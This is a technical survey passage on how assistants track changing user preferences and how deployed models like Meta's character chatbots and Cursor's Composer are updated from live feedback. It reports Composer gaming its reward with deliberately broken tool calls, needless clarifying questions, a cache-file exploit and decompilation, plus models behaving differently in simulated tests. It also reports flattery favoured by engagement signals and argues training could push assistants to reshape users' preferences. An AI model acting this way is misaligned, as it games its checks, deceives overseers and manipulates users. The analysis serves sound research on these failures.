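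The difficulty is that the history mentions the event without stating what the user now wants. In a follow-up with 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, different versions of the evidence:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
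| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the models were not simply losing the evidence in a long text. Adding one explicit sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Search tools worsened results for the five older models tested with them, because a conversation about a fire does not resemble a question about confidence. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, whereas picking the same number of passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

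The correct answers are not arbitrary, since a majority of three readers picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. The readers saw the conversation about the event and knew the old preference and which aspect of it was in question. Their task was much easier than the models' because someone had already found the evidence for them.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

Even if no event explains the change, an assistant can follow it by trusting new feedback more than old. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO in this way, in work that first appeared in 2024. Their starting point is a Bradley-Terry model whose rewards may change with time. Training aims at the rewards of the present, $T$, and gives each older comparison less influence:

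$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \lambda^{T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with one extra factor. The discount $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $t_i$ is the period in which someone made comparison $i$. The latest comparisons have weight 1, those from the previous period have weight $\lambda$, and so on. With $\lambda=1$ the method is ordinary DPO.

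Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and every week brings the same amount of feedback. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. If a user's preference changes, the feedback from before the change still has a share of $0.9^k$ of the total weight $k$ weeks later. That share is 53% after six weeks and 48% after seven, so the new feedback takes seven weeks to outweigh the old. A lower discount would react faster but rely on less data. The standard measure of how much data a weighted average really uses is

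$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

For a discount of 0.9, this gives 19 weeks' worth, however long the history is.

| Discount per week | Weeks until new feedback outweighs old | Weeks' worth of data behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.97 | 23 | 66 |

Nineteen weeks of feedback is plenty when it comes from thousands of users. For one user who makes one comparison a week, the estimate of how often they prefer the shorter answer has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The estimate also lags behind changes in preference. If the true figure jumped from 20% to 80%, the weighted average would be expected to reach only 51% after seven weeks.

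The main alternative to discounting is a sliding window, which counts everything from the last $w$ periods equally and ignores the rest. A window of 19 weeks uses as much data as a discount of 0.9. After a sudden change, new feedback takes ten weeks to outweigh the old with the window, compared with seven with the discount. But after 19 weeks the window has dropped all the old feedback, while the discount still gives it 14% of the weight.

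Son and colleagues compared the discount and the window on artificial data, using a simple policy with eight parameters. The data covered 100 periods, with 20 comparisons in each. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third, changed gradually during the second and stayed fixed again in the last. They then tested whether the trained policy ranked pairs of responses correctly in period 101. Both methods clearly beat ordinary DPO. Any discount between 0.5 and 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy, while the window worked best at 33 periods, almost exactly the time since preferences had settled. A window of 10 ended up about as accurate but took longer to train, and windows that reached back into the period of change did worse. A short window loses little accuracy in this test because 200 comparisons are enough to learn eight parameters fairly well.

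They then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three kinds of simulated drift. In the first, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, barely helped. In the second, the labels came from one reward model before a certain date and from a different one afterwards. The discount made little difference when the two models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, but its advantage reached about 20 points when they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch was recent. In the third, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the advantage was more than 10 points when the move was gradual. Discounting did no harm when there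 was no drift.

These results make discounting look easier than it would be in practice. For the sudden version of the third test, the researchers calculated the discount from the date of the change, which a developer would not know. The discount was 0.91 for a change in period 51 and 0.76 for one in period 81. Real preferences also don't often reverse on 90% of comparisons. Finally, the tests measured how well the model ranked existing pairs of responses, not whether users would like what it wrote.

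### Regret against a moving target

Researchers compare tracking methods by regret, the reward a system misses by not acting in the best possible way. Ordinary regret compares the system with the best single policy for the whole period, which is a poor standard when preferences change. Suppose a user wants detailed answers for 50 weeks and short ones for the next 50, and the system earns 1 point for each week it gets right. An assistant that always gives detailed answers earns 50 points, and no fixed policy can earn more, so its ordinary regret is zero even though it gets the last 50 weeks wrong.

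Dynamic regret compares the system with the best policy at each moment:

$$\text{Dynamic regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_t(\pi_t^*)-J_t(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $J_t(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy under the preferences of period $t$, $\pi_t$ is the system's policy and $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy. The assistant that always gives detail has a dynamic regret of 50. If the user says every week which style they would have liked, an assistant using a discount of 0.9 chooses the wrong style only for the seven weeks it takes to switch, so its dynamic regret is 7.

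How low the regret can be depends on how much preferences move. The usual measure is the variation budget $B_T$, the total distance that the parameters of the best policy travel. Son and colleagues consider only the regret in the present period, because their model is trained once on old data. For a simple class of policies with $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, they prove that it is at most of the order of

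$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If the total drift stays the same, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows along with the data and the bound gets worse, so a longer history offers no guarantee of a better result. The bound holds for a discount of $1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, which is lower when there is more drift. In the artificial test it works out at about 0.94, well inside the range that did well, but calculating it requires knowing the total drift beforehand.

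The KL penalty can also tie a model to old preferences if the reference model is out of date. *ATLAS* (2026) finds that a system with a fixed reference can keep losing reward in every period, while regularly replacing the reference with a newer model can make the average loss shrink over time. The analysis assumes a short list of possible responses and linear preferences, so it supports updating the reference but does not show how large the effect is in a language model.

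### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting and windowing phase out old feedback at the same rate for every preference. But a user who now wants shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones, in the same language as before. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue that most drift is partial in this way, and that phasing out all old feedback means using new feedback to relearn preferences that never changed.

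Their system leaves the language models alone and chooses among responses that several of them have written. A small neural network predicts the user's rating $\mu$ for each response. The system also keeps an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each, which is low for responses that resemble many it has already tried, and an average $e_u$ of its recent prediction errors for that user. It picks the response with the highest value of

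$$\mu+4\,e_u\,\sigma$$

When predictions are accurate, $e_u$ is small and the system picks the response with the best predicted rating. When predictions fail, it tries responses whose predicted ratings are more uncertain. If an error is larger than the recent average, the system also increases the uncertainty for responses with similar features. A surprising reaction to a long answer therefore increases uncertainty about the user's preferred length, but not about their preferred language.

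The researchers tested the system on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, after artificially reversing the preferences of half of them. It earned 4 points more out of 100 than always picking the best prediction, and between 3 and 10 more than methods with windows or discounts. A model that never updated did worse than choosing at random. However, the test may not represent partial drift very well, such as when a user starts to want shorter answers. In the paper's theory, a flip reverses all of a user's ratings, so their favourite response becomes their least favourite.

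Reacting quickly also makes the system sensitive to noise. After each rating, the new average error is 0.3 times the old average plus 0.7 times the latest error. If the average is 0.1 and one odd rating produces an error of 0.6, the average rises to 0.45 and the system starts to experiment. After one more ordinary rating, the average falls back to about 0.2. The system raises uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, and the kind of ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues measured probably triggers many of these increases.

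Preferences can also change within a single conversation. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) reduces the weight of earlier turns faster when the latest message closely resembles something the user said before, assuming that "I don't love spicy food" is probably a correction of "I love spicy food". But people also repeat themselves without changing their minds. In the paper's main example, a user who said they love spicy food now has a stomach ache. The two messages share few words, so this rule would tend to keep the old preference at full weight. The stomach ache is arguably not drift either, since the user will probably want spicy food again after recovering.

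### Fast and slow preference vectors

Retraining a language model for every user would be expensive, so Hao and colleagues keep the model fixed and store a small amount of information about each person. A separate model reads the conversation and writes preference cards, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". For each new request, the system finds up to 64 cards that might apply, scores their relevance and adds the best three to the prompt. It also automatically adds a few preferences that always apply.

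Two lists of 256 numbers, called vectors, adjust the scores to the user. The slow vector lasts from one session to the next and is meant to capture stable preferences. The fast vector starts at zero in every session and shrinks by 10% each turn. The score of card $m$, whose content a third vector $v_m$ represents, is

$$\text{relevance}(m)+(2z_{\text{slow}}+5z_{\text{fast}})\cdot v_m$$

After each reply, the system looks for keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" give a reward of −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" give up to +1. A change of subject weakens the reward. Both vectors then move towards the cards the system used if the reward was better than usual for that user, and away from them if it was worse:

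$$\Delta z=\eta\,g\,(\hat r-b)\,(v_{\text{used}}-\bar v)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward, $b$ is the user's average reward and $\bar v$ is the average of the candidate cards, weighted by how likely the system was to choose each one. The factor $g$ is a guess at how much the choice of cards was responsible for the reward. For example, $g$ is 0.9 when an unhappy user got no relevant card, and 0.2 when the card was relevant but the language model presumably ignored it. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01 for the slow vector and 0.05 for the fast one.

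Suppose the system uses a card saying "at most three sentences" and the user answers "thanks". The reward is 1, the user's average reward is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.6. If the card scores 1 for brevity and the average candidate scores 0.2, the slow vector moves towards brevity by 0.004 and the fast one by 0.019. Weighted by 2 and 5, these changes raise the score of similar cards by about 0.008 and 0.096. Ten turns later the fast vector's contribution has fallen to 0.033, and in the next session only the slow vector's 0.008 remains. The effect of a wish for short answers therefore fades unless the wish recurs in many sessions, in which case it accumulates.

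The researchers tested this on mathematics and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions with every version of the assistant. Each session lasted at most ten turns.

| Memory | Tasks solved | Sessions timed out | Tokens typed by the user per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| All past conversations | 52.4% | 31.4% | 214 |
| All preference cards | 50.9% | 33.4% | 227 |
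| Relevant cards, no vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| Written summary of each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Relevant cards and both vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

The vectors did not significantly increase the number of tasks solved compared with written summaries. Users typed about 7% less and fewer sessions timed out, but the timeout result (p = 0.046) comes from a one-sided test and would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Compared with cards alone, timeouts fell by 18 points, which is hard to explain because the slow vectors had an average length of just 0.0033 after 60 sessions, less than the single update in the example. If the card vectors have a length of about 1, the slow vector could rarely have changed which cards the system chose. A smaller test with each vector switched off suggests that both help, but using both solved only six more tasks out of 150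 than using neither.

The keyword reward is crude. It would count "thanks for trying" as praise, the mistake that damaged Kongsilp's early models, and "continue" may only mean that the answer stopped halfway. Hao and colleagues report that deleting half of the negative keywords did not change the slow vectors at all, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But an effect of exactly zero more likely means that the simulated users never typed those words. Adding unreliable negative keywords doubled the vectors' length and largely changed their direction. The method also depends on $g$, because without it the vectors grew to more than five times their normal length.

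### Written memory

Written summaries did nearly as well as the vectors, and people can read and correct them. Summaries can also record the condition attached to a preference, as in "since March, wants short answers when fixing faults at work". A vector cannot express that on its own and can only favour existing cards. Hao and colleagues found that their small assistant followed prose summaries more readily than structured rules. However, summaries require an extra call to a language model after every session, and they can leave out what matters. In *HorizonBench*, both newer models did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, despite instructions to record any preference that had changed and why.

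Vectors update immediately in response to small signs of approval or annoyance that a summary might omit, so a system could use both. After a run of complaints, the assistant could ask whether the user's preference has changed and record the answer. The added sentences in *HorizonBench* suggest that such an explicit record would help, although neither study tested the combination.

The comparison between vectors and summaries also didn't test how well either tracks drift, because the simulated users had the same preferences in all 60 sessions. The slow vector could be slow to adapt to a real change because it adds up every update since the first session without discounting old ones. After a year of praise for detailed answers, it might take many months of complaints to reverse the learned preference.

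## Updating a deployed model from live use

Vectors and summaries like these store what one user wants and leave the language model unchanged. Developers can also train the model itself on user feedback, which changes its answers to everyone. Both methods count as online adaptation, because the system's behaviour changes during deployment in response to new feedback, but a mistake in training the model affects many more people.

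### What changes, and how often

Suppose a user replies "shorter, please". The reply joins the context, the text the model receives before it writes, so the next answer can be shorter without any storage or training. If the system saves a note that this user likes short answers, it changes the user state, and tomorrow's conversation starts from that note. If the reply becomes training data, it changes the weights, the parameters all users share, so other people's answers get slightly shorter too.

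| What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One user, in one conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| User state | One user | Until someone edits it | Delete the note |
| Weights | Everyone | Until further training reverses it | Restore an earlier model |

Restoring an earlier model also discards any improvements from the update, which is a reason to put as much as possible into the first two rows. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the context as "fast" weights and the parameters as "slow" ones, and improves both together. On reasoning tasks, this needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone needed, and left the model up to 70% closer to its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The tasks did not involve users' preferences, but a chat assistant could similarly store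 each person's tastes in the user state and only widely shared lessons in the weights.

Developers also choose how often to update. AI Engineer's (2026) notes on a conference talk describe a range from training once on old logs, to updating in daily batches, to learning from each request before serving the next. Many companies are still at the first stage. Meta and Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, have both published accounts of repeatedly updating a model's weights. Each update took weeks at Meta and takes hours at Cursor.

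### Meta's cycle

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All started from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by the following spring, one every three to six weeks.

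Each cycle begins with recent conversations. Software removes unsafe content, identifying details and near-duplicate prompts, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two responses. Their choices train a Bradley-Terry reward model, which supplies the main reward.

The next step is rejection sampling. For each recent prompt, a model generates several responses, the reward model scores them, and the best one is added to the training data if its score is high enough. The chat model learns to imitate these responses. A short round of DPO then fixes urgent safety and style problems, and reinforcement learning directly raises the reward model's score. This training optimizes each response separately, although Meta's real goal is to increase how much people use the characters over a week.

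For the reinforcement learning stage, Meta favours prompts where the model's own responses get very different scores. Its earlier method of choosing prompts with low average scores selected four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because the reward model gives long conversations low scores regardless of quality. If a candidate model passes automated tests and withstands attempts to provoke unsafe replies, Meta gives it to a random share of users, typically 10%, for a week, while another 10% keep the current version.

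### Why users' signals only select data

Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It kept only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up, and used them as extra scores when ranking responses for rejection sampling, but not as rewards to maximise in reinforcement learning.

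Nie and colleagues found four biases in these signals. Users tend to leave an early clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions. They also react when they say goodbye, which rewards farewells and flattery, much as heart reactions did in Meta's RLUF experiment. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor can score well by recognising the type. Finally, a user who was happy three turns ago is more likely to react well now, regardless of the latest reply.

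The first two biases favour particular responses, and training can exploit them. The last two do less direct harm. All candidate responses to a prompt share the same topic and history, so these biases mostly cancel when training compares the candidates. But a predictor that relies on them learns little about which response is better.

Rejection sampling limits the damage because choosing among a few responses optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Annotators' comparisons are also easier to control, and Meta removes pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis. But the annotators still judge which response is more engaging, so Meta is still optimising for engagement, with a cleaner measure of it.

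### Eight live tests and a failed version

Meta measures the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which users engaged with the characters. Depth is the total engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. Because depth excludes users who didn't engage, a version of the model that drives away casual users can raise depth, but it would lower breadth.

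The table gives the change from the previous version in each seven-day test, with an approximate 95% margin. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. Meta calculated it separately for prompts from the public and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
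| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

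Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as gains on both measures, but their figures show only six, because version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. Some of the improvement came from new features. Nie and colleagues attribute all of version 9's 1.7% gain in breadth to the introduction of pictures on request. They attribute version 10's gain mainly to pictures that the characters send unprompted.

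Version 12 was over-optimised. The reward model scored its responses above the old version's on 70.7% of public prompts, but depth fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, the same kind of comparison favoured the old version. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as a ceiling, and regard a large gap between the public and internal figures as a warning.

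The 65% ceiling fits the results poorly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public prompts but were among the most successful, and a strict ceiling would have blocked version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only on a second reward model, which evaluates both responses together. Version 14 scored 64.0% on that model, and version 12, which failed, scored only 2.8 points higher, at 66.8%.

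The gap between the two kinds of prompt better distinguishes version 12, the one failure, from the other versions. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other. But with only one failure, many different rules would fit the data. Meta also retrained its reward models between versions, so a 65% win rate may mean something different each time. A high win rate is a good reason to inspect a candidate more closely, but whether it replaces the current version should depend on the live test.

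### Fresh conversations and ageing reward models

Data can go stale in the weeks between releases. Meta tested the effect by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

Both copies wrote new responses during training, so only the conversations leading up to those responses were old or recent. One likely reason for the difference is that models imitate the style of earlier turns. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to emojis already in the conversations. Old transcripts could similarly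 teach a model to imitate the style of an old version. Recent conversations may also cover different topics, and comparing the two copies does not separate the effects of topic and style.

Reward models went stale as well. Meta trained a new one on all the annotators' comparisons collected up to each of four dates in 2024 and tested each model on every batch. These are the shares of comparisons in existing conversations that each model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 0.5:

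| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model's score fell from 0.725 on its own batch to 0.572 on the next. On comparisons that annotators made during their own chats with the characters, it fell from 0.608 to 0.503, which is no better than guessing. The October model scored 0.721 on the October comparisons, so they were not simply harder.

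A change in preferences is probably the weakest explanation for this pattern. Steady drift should have lowered the September model's accuracy further with each batch, but accuracy dropped once and then levelled off. This is weak evidence against drift, since accuracy was already close to chance. The bottom row is better evidence, because the December model predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model did. If annotators had begun to prefer the kind of response they used to reject, learning the new choices should have made the old ones harder to predict. The table records only annotators' choices, so it could not show a change in what users wanted.

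Changes in the model's responses explain the pattern better. Each batch contains replies from newer versions of the model, which have new habits and faults. A reward model that learned to recognise the older versions' faults has little basis for judging the new ones until its training data includes examples of them, and learning these need not contradict what it has already learned.

Changes in annotation may also have contributed. Meta kept its guidelines nearly constant but altered some of the questions as new features and problems appeared. Test comparisons from the same batch as the training data may also share annotators, characters or even conversations with it. If so, 0.725 overstates how good the September model was, and part of the drop is not due to age.

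Meta could narrow this down fairly cheaply by asking its current annotators to judge a few hundred of the September pairs again, without seeing the old labels. If the September reward model still predicted about 72% of their choices, the annotators' standards would be the same and the new responses would be the likely cause. If it predicted far fewer, the annotators' preferences or instructions must have changed.

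Whatever the cause, a reward model that is one batch old is unreliable on the newest responses. Meta addresses this by adding each new batch of comparisons to all the earlier ones. The bottom row suggests that giving old data less weight would have helped little here, because the old comparisons did not interfere with learning the new ones.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor's assistant edits a programmer's files on request. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

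The company first learned from live use with Tab, its autocomplete model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is $p$, its expected reward is $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so the model should show nothing when $p$ is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

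*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) extends this to Composer, the model that carries out whole requests. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues consider this important because the reward is noisy, and stale data would make over-optimisation more likely.

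Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses to judge changes to the software around the model. One tracks how much of the assistant's code is still in the user's files after set periods. The other uses a language model to read the user's next message, treating a request for the next feature as a strong sign of success and a pasted error report as a sign of failure.

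Changes of subject confused the classifiers that Saito and colleagues tested on ChatGPT conversations. In programming, moving on to a new task is probably a clearer signal, because people usually need one piece of code to work before they build the next. Whether the user keeps the code is ambiguous, since code can stay in place because nobody has looked at it or be removed because the user's plans changed.

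In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the response delay fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a starting share of 80% would have risen to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or group sizes. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

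### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two unwanted habits from the loop. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions the model writes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer was never penalized for those attempts. It learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and it succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. Real attempts then average a reward of −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Broken tool calls have no effect on training, but because the probabilities of the model's options must add up to 1, they can become more common without earning a reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

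The second habit was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky edit by asking a question first. With the same made-up numbers, the edit is worth −0.6 and the question 0. Some questions are useful, but the reward kept favouring them no matter how rarely the model made edits. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling edit rate in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

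Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well there because an unwanted suggestion interrupts a user who didn't ask for one. Composer's users have asked for an edit, so a reward of 0 for doing nothing lets the model skip the work without a penalty. Meta's thumbs-up signal had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a question should be rewarded depends on whether the request was unclear, which neither signal measures.

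Asking a question instead of attempting an edit can also inflate the share of edits that users keep. Suppose users keep 54 of 60 easy edits and 20 of 40 difficult ones, which is 74% overall. If the model asks questions in place of half the difficult edits, users keep 64 of the remaining 80. The share rises to 80%, although users have received ten fewer useful edits. Developers therefore need to track how often the model edits as well as the share of edits that users keep.

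For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor added a more precise way to correct mistakes such as bad tool calls. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserts a short hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and then applies self-distillation, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' complaints.

### Should a deployed model ever stop learning?

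Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems like these should go on learning for as long as they are in use. Their argument has three premises:

1. The world is too complex for any policy the system could find in training to be the best one for good.
2. The world keeps changing after release. Conditions change, developers revise their goals, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter what it meets next.
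3. The system still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing.

If all three hold, a system that stops learning misses improvements it could have made. Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems can stop, such as a draughts program that already plays perfectly.

For a chatbot, the first two premises are easy to accept, but the third is much harder. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the reward "exists and can be trusted", and they count click-through rates as reliable feedback. Clicks can be recorded reliably, but Meta's four biases show that a user's recorded reaction can differ greatly from their judgment of the response.

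The main examples of constant updating are Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft, which used online reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers and gained over $30 million a year in revenue. Both systems improved, but neither result shows that constant updating caused the improvement. Tab's new model had a new reward as well as fresher data. A fair test would train two models with the same reward and amount of data, updating one every two hours and the other every month.

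Slower releases let developers examine a fixed model thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model gets worse as the world changes, and that human intervention to repair it carries its own risks. This is a good argument for updating a model at some point, but it does not show that an update every five hours is safer than a reviewed update every month. They concede that regular retraining is a form of continual learning, and object mainly to people, rather than the system, deciding when it happens. Cursor's experience favours keeping people involved, since engineers had to find the falling edit rate and rewrite the reward.

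Speed also limits what a release gate can check. At one version every five hours, Cursor could produce 33 in the week Meta takes to test one. Measures that take a week, such as whether users come back, can't be ready before each release. Cursor's gate relies on automated tests, including a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Jain says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that tests on live traffic catch problems that automated tests miss, such as code that satisfies an automated grader but feels worse to use. If the live tests come after release, some users will encounter such problems before the tests catch them.

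Automated tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and try tricks in it. This supports training on real use, but it also means that a good score in a simulated test may not carry over to users.

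Small losses can also add up. A gate that stops only significant regressions might let through an update that lowers some quality by 0.1 percentage points. At nearly five updates a day, such losses would total 14 points in a month. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

Slow releases also have drawbacks. A fault can last for weeks unless developers restore the previous version, and Meta's tests show how quickly prompts and reward models go out of date. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version for when learning goes wrong, which would suit either schedule. The right pace depends mostly on how long it takes to find out whether an update was good. Cursor's users typically react within an hour of receiving an edit, so a five-hour cycle can use their reactions. If a companion chatbot's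 effects take three months to appear, updating it every five hours means releasing hundreds of versions before anyone knows whether the first one did harm.

### Do users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the exploits occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

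Users can expose an exploit only if they notice that something is wrong, react in a way the system records, and have that reaction reach the reward or an engineer. When Composer made broken tool calls, users may well have noticed that their task had failed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the reactions did not reach the reward. Users did not notice the problem with the clarifying questions, because any one of them could look reasonable and only the overall edit rate showed that there were too many.

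Developers can also catch some exploits in simulation, without live users. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from existing programs and had the model rebuild them. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor's automated monitoring tools found both exploits.

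The claim holds best when failure is obvious. If the code crashes, the user sees an error message and usually pastes it into the next request. But if the code works and lets strangers read the customer database, the user may keep it for months, and Cursor's measure of surviving code would count it as a success. Kongsilp's simulated customers made a similar mistake when they thanked an assistant that had failed.

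As assistants take on longer tasks, users will have more to inspect. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That depends on whether users check the result. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in AI-assisted programming. The assistant's developers can do part of this checking by running security scans and additional tests on a random sample of the code that users kept, including code that drew no complaint.

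## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

Meta and Cursor train new versions of a model on the reactions of people who have been using the old ones. If an old version changed what those people want, the new one learns from the changed preferences. The part of preference drift that the system causes is called induced preference shift. It is the difference between what users prefer now and what they would have preferred without the system.

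Suppose a student asks a programming assistant for explanations because she wants to understand her code. Good explanations are hard to write, so she is only moderately pleased with them. If she came to want finished code instead, the assistant could please her more easily. Training might then push the assistant towards bringing that change about, even though no developer asked for it. The argument runs:

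1. Conversation with the system can change what a user prefers.
2. The reward counts how satisfied users are under the preferences they have by then.
3. Training looks far enough ahead to find changes that pay off later, or selects among enough variants to come across one.
4. Training therefore favours systems that make their users easier to satisfy.

### When changing a taste pays off

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each period, such as a conversation or a week, that it spends explaining code to the student. It could instead spend one period talking her out of her interest in how code works, which earns 0. From then on she wants finished code, and supplying it earns 2 per period. Finished code is worth 0 by her original preferences.

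| Periods | Keep explaining | Change her taste, then supply code | The same, scored by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 0 |

The options tie at two periods, and changing her taste wins from three. More generally, suppose the change takes $k$ periods and raises the reward per period from $a$ to $b$. Over $H$ periods it pays when $b(H-k)>aH$, or

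$$H>\frac{bk}{b-a}$$

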